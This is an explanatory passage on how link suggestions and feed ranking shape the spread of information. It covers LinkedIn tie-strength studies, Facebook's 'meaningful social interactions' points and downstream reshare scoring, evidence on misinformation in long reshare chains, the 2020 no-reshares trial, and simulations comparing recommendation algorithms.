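Researchers counted a job move through a tie when one person joined a company where the other had already worked for at least a year, and the two had been connected for at least a year before the move. One of their measures of strength was

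M / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ − M − 2)

where M is the number of mutual connections and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are the two people's total connections. If Ana has 52 connections, Ben has 62 and they share 12, the strength of their tie is 12/100, or 0.12.

The experiments suggested that strong ties were not better for finding jobs, although simple correlations had suggested they were. The chance of a job move rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten, then fell. When tie strength was measured by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most and the strongest helped least. Weak ties led to more job applications in highly digital industries, while strong ties led to more in some less digital ones.

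The study measured job outcomes, not the variety of information people received. New information is one explanation for the benefit of weak ties, but a contact can also help by recommending someone to an employer. That could be why people with almost no mutual connections were less useful than those with around ten, since a near-stranger can't say much about a candidate. If so, the ties most useful for hearing unfamiliar opinions may be weaker than those most useful for getting a job.

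Still, the result is evidence against ranking suggestions by mutual contacts alone. LinkedIn members often have hundreds of connections, so the people at the top of such a ranking could easily have mutual-contact counts well past the peak.

### When people decline

A suggested link spreads nothing if the user declines it. The expected benefit of a suggestion is therefore

chance of acceptance × extra spread if accepted

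so accuracy becomes part of the spread objective. In the network of eight, suppose Ana and Ben have a 40% chance of connecting, and Cara and Ella have a 5% chance. The expected gain in total reach is 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 for the link within the group and 0.05 × 7.6 = 0.38 for the bridge. The bridge becomes the better suggestion once its chance of acceptance exceeds about 7%.

Hou and colleagues' 2025 score for game invitations has the same form, and it improved both accuracy and spread. The methods for choosing new links account for acceptance less directly. NetGel doesn't account for it at all. Chaoji and colleagues filter candidates by similarity, which rules out some links but doesn't distinguish a link with a 40% chance of acceptance from one with a 5% chance. Corò and colleagues deliberately rank links by influence rather than by how likely people are to form them. Their links also pose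 a problem on a site like Twitter, where a well-connected person has to follow a seed for the seed's posts to reach them. The seed can't make this happen by accepting a recommendation.

In *Link Recommendation for Promoting Information Diffusion in Social Networks*, Li, Xu and colleagues come closer to the formula. They multiply the number of common contacts by a "diffusion degree", which is high for people who connect others in different groups. In simulations on an email network and a network of Amazon products, this method spread information further than ranking by common contacts alone. But two people with no common contacts score zero, so the method would never suggest Cara to Ella.

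D'Angelo and colleagues describe a method by Yu and colleagues that considers both the success rate of suggestions and the network's algebraic connectivity. Algebraic connectivity is also an eigenvalue measure, but unlike λ1 it is low when only a few links connect two large parts of a network, so it puts more weight on bridges. The method improved spread in experiments but has no proven guarantee.

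Taking into account how likely users are to accept a suggestion can also bring back the bias towards popular accounts. Twitter users accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts far more often than average, and those accounts may also score well on spread because of their large audiences. Giving much weight to how much two people are expected to interact could also push down some of the most useful links. LinkedIn's algorithm combines this expected engagement with the chance that one person sends an invitation and the chance that the other accepts. On Facebook, however, most of the spread came through friends who had not recently interacted.

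In Gauthier and colleagues' 2026 experiment, X's ranked feed also changed whom people followed, so a platform's feed could undo some of the benefit of suggesting bridges. Timing may matter too, based on Koley and Digrajkar's simulation of early and late recommendations. A platform could test this by suggesting a few bridges to some new users when they join, then checking months later how many they accepted and which posts reached them through those links.

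## What spreads when a platform ranks for resharing

In 2018, Facebook began ranking posts partly by how much activity they would prompt among users, including after people reshared them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to help people interact more with friends and family, a goal the company called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Much of what is publicly known about the results comes from leaked internal documents and reporting on them, notably Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

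### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook measured its success at this goal with a points system:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook ranked posts in the feed to encourage as many of these interactions as possible. A comment could earn 30 points whether it was furious or kind.

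Another part of the ranking, downstream MSI, moved a post up a user's feed if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. In a simplified, invented example, Ana has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it, so the photo's expected score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.60. She has a 4% chance of liking a political post, a 1% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of resharing it without text, so it scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.39 and ranks below the photo.

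Now suppose that a reshare would bring the political post to 50 people, who would respond as Ana does. Each round of resharing reaches half as many people as the last, and the whole chain adds another 0.39 points. The political post now scores 0.78, more than the photo, which nobody would reshare. The system shows Ana the political post because of how people further down the chain would respond to it. HeteroIR, the Tencent system described earlier, counts onward spread in much the same way.

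By the company's own measures, the change partly worked. In tests in August 2018, it slowed a steep fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, although they spent less time there. Zuckerberg had predicted the drop in time spent and presented the change as good for users' well-being. Internal memos give a second motive, the fall in likes, comments and reshares during 2017.

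Facebook surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt their feeds had got worse. But one memo reported that people found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and that posts from close connections were more trustworthy. This complicates the case for weak ties, because it suggests that the additional information they spread is less reliable.

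### False posts in long chains

If Ana reshares a post and Ben reshares her copy, Ben's friends see the post at a depth of two. *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook's Own Research* (Kantrowitz, 2021), quoted in Social Media Today, reports what Facebook staff found when they studied how often posts at different depths contained misinformation. People were four times as likely to see misinformation in a share of a share as in a typical photo or link, and five to ten times as likely after a few more shares. In India, they were twenty times as likely to see it in deep reshares.

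About 38% of views of links to misinformation and 65% of views of photos containing it came after two reshares. For posts from Facebook Pages, which publishers and other organisations use, only about 20% of views came after two or more reshares.

Research using Facebook's data on the 2020 election suggests the same. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation relied on long chains of person-to-person sharing, driven by a small number of active users, while other posts mostly spread from one source to many people at once. One likely reason is that a newspaper with a million followers can reach a large audience without a chain. If so, a ranking term that rewards long chains will favour posts that depend on them, such as misinformation, even though spreading through a long chain doesn't make a post false.

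The evidence on anger is weaker. According to internal memos, "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", and Facebook's data scientists concluded that giving reshares so much weight had made angry voices louder. Hagey and Horwitz's claim that Facebook as a whole became angrier summarizes such warnings, and they give no measurement of anger across the platform before and after the change. The closest evidence is a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months. But that period began before the ranking change, with the autumn 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain the rise.

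### Limits on depth and speed

Staff proposed several ways to weaken the incentive. An undated internal plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a one-month test of three of them in countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence. The test would have covered 4% of users, a quarter of them in the control group.

| Change | What it does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Reshare speed limit | Slows posts that are moving quickly down a chain | "Proven effects" on misinformation and inflammatory posts; no figures |
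| Depth demotion | Shows fewer people posts at a depth of two or more | "Proven effects" on both; a staff comment adds that it reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |
| No downstream term | Stops ranking posts by predicted activity further down the chain | Early tests on civic and health posts reduced false content |

None of this measures the size of an effect, and the plan was written before the test it describes. Other leaked documents that Gizmodo lists include a "Max Reshare Depth Experiment" and the launch of a change to reduce the influence of angry reactions, but the titles alone don't show how well either worked. WhatsApp, which Facebook also owns, reported that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70% after it tightened its limits on forwarding. This shows that a limit can stop messages travelling, but not whether the messages it stopped were false.

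The staff behind the plan liked these changes because they did not depend on judging individual posts. Fact-checkers and automated classifiers missed much of the harmful content in at-risk countries, whereas a rule based on reshare depth applies to all content. It therefore affects a lot of harmless content too. If misinformation appeared in 1% of typical posts and four times as often in shares of shares, 96% of the posts that a depth rule demoted would not contain misinformation.

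Facebook removed the downstream term for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other posts. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Hagey and Horwitz infer from the documents that he resisted some fixes because they might reduce engagement, and the memo supports that inference for this proposal.

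His condition was hard to meet because comments and reshares on a false post count towards MSI. Removing the post from feeds therefore lowers the score unless people interact just as much with whatever replaces it.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of ranking, said that people will exploit any system that optimises for something, and that the company had a team to find and fix such problems. In 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom explained that the drawbacks of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects outweighed the benefits. He thereby conceded part of the staff's case, although Stone's point about the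 longer history of polarisation remains valid.

### A feed without reshares

The randomised trial mentioned earlier gives better evidence of what reshares add to a feed, because it removed them altogether. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave one group of consenting American Facebook users feeds with no reshares and left a control group's feeds unchanged (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). Reshares make up more than a quarter of the posts that Facebook users see, according to IDDP's 2023 publication of the same title.

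Without reshares, people saw much less political news and clicked on less partisan news. R Street's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* quotes the paper's finding that the share of content from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third. Removing reshares also took away reliable reporting. People knew less about recent news, although the researchers are unsure whether this would hold for all Facebook users.

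The balance between political sides hardly moved. Tech Policy Press gives these figures for what people saw:

| Source | With reshares | Without reshares |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Moderate | 22.6% | 26.2% |

Reshares increased the proportion of posts from both partisan categories and reduced the proportion from the middle. Within those two categories, about 28% of posts came from the other side, with or without reshares. Removing reshares also made the feed less personal, because friends' posts fell by 10 percentage points as a share of what people saw and were mostly replaced by posts from Groups. Time on Facebook fell by only about 5%, much less than it did with the chronological feed in the same project.

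Guess and colleagues had expected removing reshares to reduce polarisation, but found no significant effect on it or on any other political attitude they measured. A later paper from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that exposure to untrustworthy sources had no effect on attitudes, and that this exposure was concentrated among some users. Changes in attitudes may be hard to detect in the three months around a bitterly fought election.

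The change in Facebook's ranking after the election, described earlier, may also have left the control group's feed with unusually little untrustworthy content. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) describes the change as a series of temporary emergency measures against false claims about voter fraud. In a normal period, removing reshares might have cut untrustworthy content by more than a third.

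The trial also tested reshares themselves rather than ranking for them. Facebook could stop favouring posts that are likely to be widely reshared and still let people reshare them. That might preserve more of the news that people lost in the trial, but nobody has published an experiment comparing the two approaches.

### Which algorithms spread false stories

Researchers outside the platforms have used simulations to compare the effects of different recommenders. Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023), in *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, used two sets of Twitter data, one on political news (1,028 users) and one on health news (5,406 users). Fact-checkers or expert reviewers had rated each story. For each algorithm, the simulation worked as follows:

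1. The algorithm recommends ten stories to each user.
2. Everyone whose list contains a given false story shares it.
3. The story spreads to their followers, either with a separate chance from each account that a follower sees sharing it (the cascade model) or once enough of those accounts have shared it (the threshold model).
4. The spread is the percentage of all users who end up sharing the story, averaged over 100 runs.

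| Recommender | Political news: cascade | Political news: threshold | Health news: cascade | Health news: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-shared stories | 73% | 52% | 46% | 28% |
| Tastes of followed accounts | 64% | 36% | 99% | 99% |
| Collaborative filtering, three versions | 52–56% | 12–15% | 38–42% | 2% |
| Similar text to past shares | 48% | 7% | 37% | 2% |

The recommender in the second row pulls each user's vector towards those of the accounts they follow, as DiffNet does, so connected users tend to get the same stories.

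Much of the difference arises before anyone reshares anything. On the health data, that recommender put false stories on the lists of 5,256 users (97%), so the stories had almost nobody left to spread to. The most-shared list reached 27% of users directly, and the threshold model raised that only to 28%. These networks have very few links, with fewer than one follow per user in the health data, which inflates the other cascade figures, as it did in the simulation of seeded links on Twitter described earlier.

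The comparison, then, mostly measures how many people an algorithm shows the same false story, not how many false stories each person sees. Collaborative filtering put more false stories in users' lists than the other methods in the table did, but it spread each one less widely than the most-shared list did. A platform that wanted to limit the reach of the worst hoax could choose a different algorithm than a platform that wanted to limit each user's exposure to hoaxes.

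Pathak and colleagues simulated only the spread of false stories. A list of the most-shared stories would presumably spread a popular true story just as far, so the results don't show that any of these algorithms favours falsehood over truth once people start sharing.

Muñoz, Barba-Rojas and colleagues (2025) compared 12 algorithms in *The Role of Recommendation Algorithms in the Formation of Disinformation Networks*, using posts from 275 Spanish-speaking Twitter accounts that had spread disinformation and 275 journalists' accounts. Each week, every algorithm recommended ten posts to each user, and simulated users most often retweeted those near the top of the list. The researchers then linked each user to the people they had retweeted and examined the network among the disinformation accounts. One measure was efficiency, which is higher when short paths connect more of the accounts, so that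 a message can spread quickly.

| Algorithm | Basis for recommendations | Accuracy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | Meaning of the text | 0.211 | 0.047 |
| ConsisRec | Selected similar contacts | 0.203 | 0.035 |
| LIWC | Emotional and topical word types | 0.178 | 0.018 |
| DeepRank | Text and connections | 0.083 | 0.055 |
| Collaborative filtering | Similar users | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| Random | None | 0.037 | 0.059 |

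Muñoz and colleagues consider Word2Vec and DeepRank especially dangerous and say that more accurate algorithms often create networks that are more open to disinformation. Their figures give little support to the general claim. Across all 12 algorithms, the correlation between accuracy and network efficiency is slightly negative, at about −0.2. LIWC was among the more accurate algorithms but produced the least efficient network. ConsisRec was nearly as accurate as Word2Vec, and its network was less tightly connected, so an accurate system doesn't necessarily bring these accounts closer together.

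The random recommender's high score is a reason for caution about the measure, since an algorithm that connected journalists this well would look like a success. Random recommendations shorten paths by linking people who would otherwise be unconnected, whatever the posts contain.

### What people learn to post

In all these simulations, the supply of posts is fixed. On a real platform, people who want an audience notice which posts do well and write more like them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking therefore acts as a selection environment where some kinds of message survive and multiply. On this view, ranking can gradually change the posts available to everyone even if experiments lasting a few months find little effect on readers' opinions. The article is a commentary and does not test this claim. The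 political scientist Kevin Munger goes further, arguing from his own model of social media that audience feedback to content creators is by far the largest effect.

In the Facebook documents, two of the company's researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated the ranking change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

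Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained in an email to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He pointed to a post about things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If Facebook had classified every comment as significant, together they would have counted as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

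It seems likely that the ranking changed what some of these witnesses posted, though one team's estimate isn't enough to establish how much it changed posts across the platform. All of the witnesses had an interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party whose posts have become nastier may prefer to blame Facebook. But the accounts come from several countries and from businesses as well as politicians, and the parties were admitting to something unflattering.

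Trials that change individual users' feeds would miss most of such an effect. Suppose half of a party's posts are negative, and a chronological feed shows them in that proportion. The platform then introduces a ranking that gives negative posts twice the reach of positive ones, and the party responds by making 80% of its posts negative. Negative posts now make up (2 × 80) / (2 × 80 + 20), or 89%, of what people see from the party. A researcher who moves some users back to a chronological feed finds that 80% of the party's posts they see are negative, and estimates the effect of ranking at 9 percentage points. The full effect is 39 points, because without the ranking the figure would still be 50%.

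The reshare trial has the same limitation. Politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently for the small number of people who could not see reshares, so people with and without reshares in their feeds all saw material written for a platform that rewarded sharing. To measure how ranking affects what people post, a researcher would have to change it for a whole country or language and compare how posts changed there with how they changed elsewhere. Facebook removed the downstream term for civic and health posts, which might have allowed a similar comparison between those subjects and others.

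### A separate judgement of value

Neither Facebook's points nor λ1 depends on whether a post is true. Suppose an accurate report would reach 1,000 people and a hoax on the same subject would reach 3,000. A system that maximises spread picks the hoax. If each reader of the report counts as +1 and each reader of the hoax as −1, the totals are 1,000 and −3,000, so a system that maximises total value picks the report. Those values have to come from somewhere other than the social graph or the record of shares.

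Diversity scores don't supply them either. A feed of ten hoaxes on ten topics has a topic entropy of ln 10, the maximum for ten topics.

A platform could get the values from fact-checkers, from ratings of sources, or by asking users whether they were glad to have seen a post. But fact-checkers reach few posts, a rating of a whole source misjudges its best and worst work, and people can be glad to have seen something false. Political disagreement makes all three contentious, which is partly why Facebook's staff found general limits on virality easier to defend. These limits also involve a judgement about value, because they treat less spread as better for every kind of post. The people who stopped seeing reshares in 2020 also ended up knowing less about the news.

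Whatever values a platform chooses, it would need to test changes against them separately from the amount of sharing. For the downstream term, the company would have had to decide in advance how much MSI it would give up for a given fall in views of false posts.
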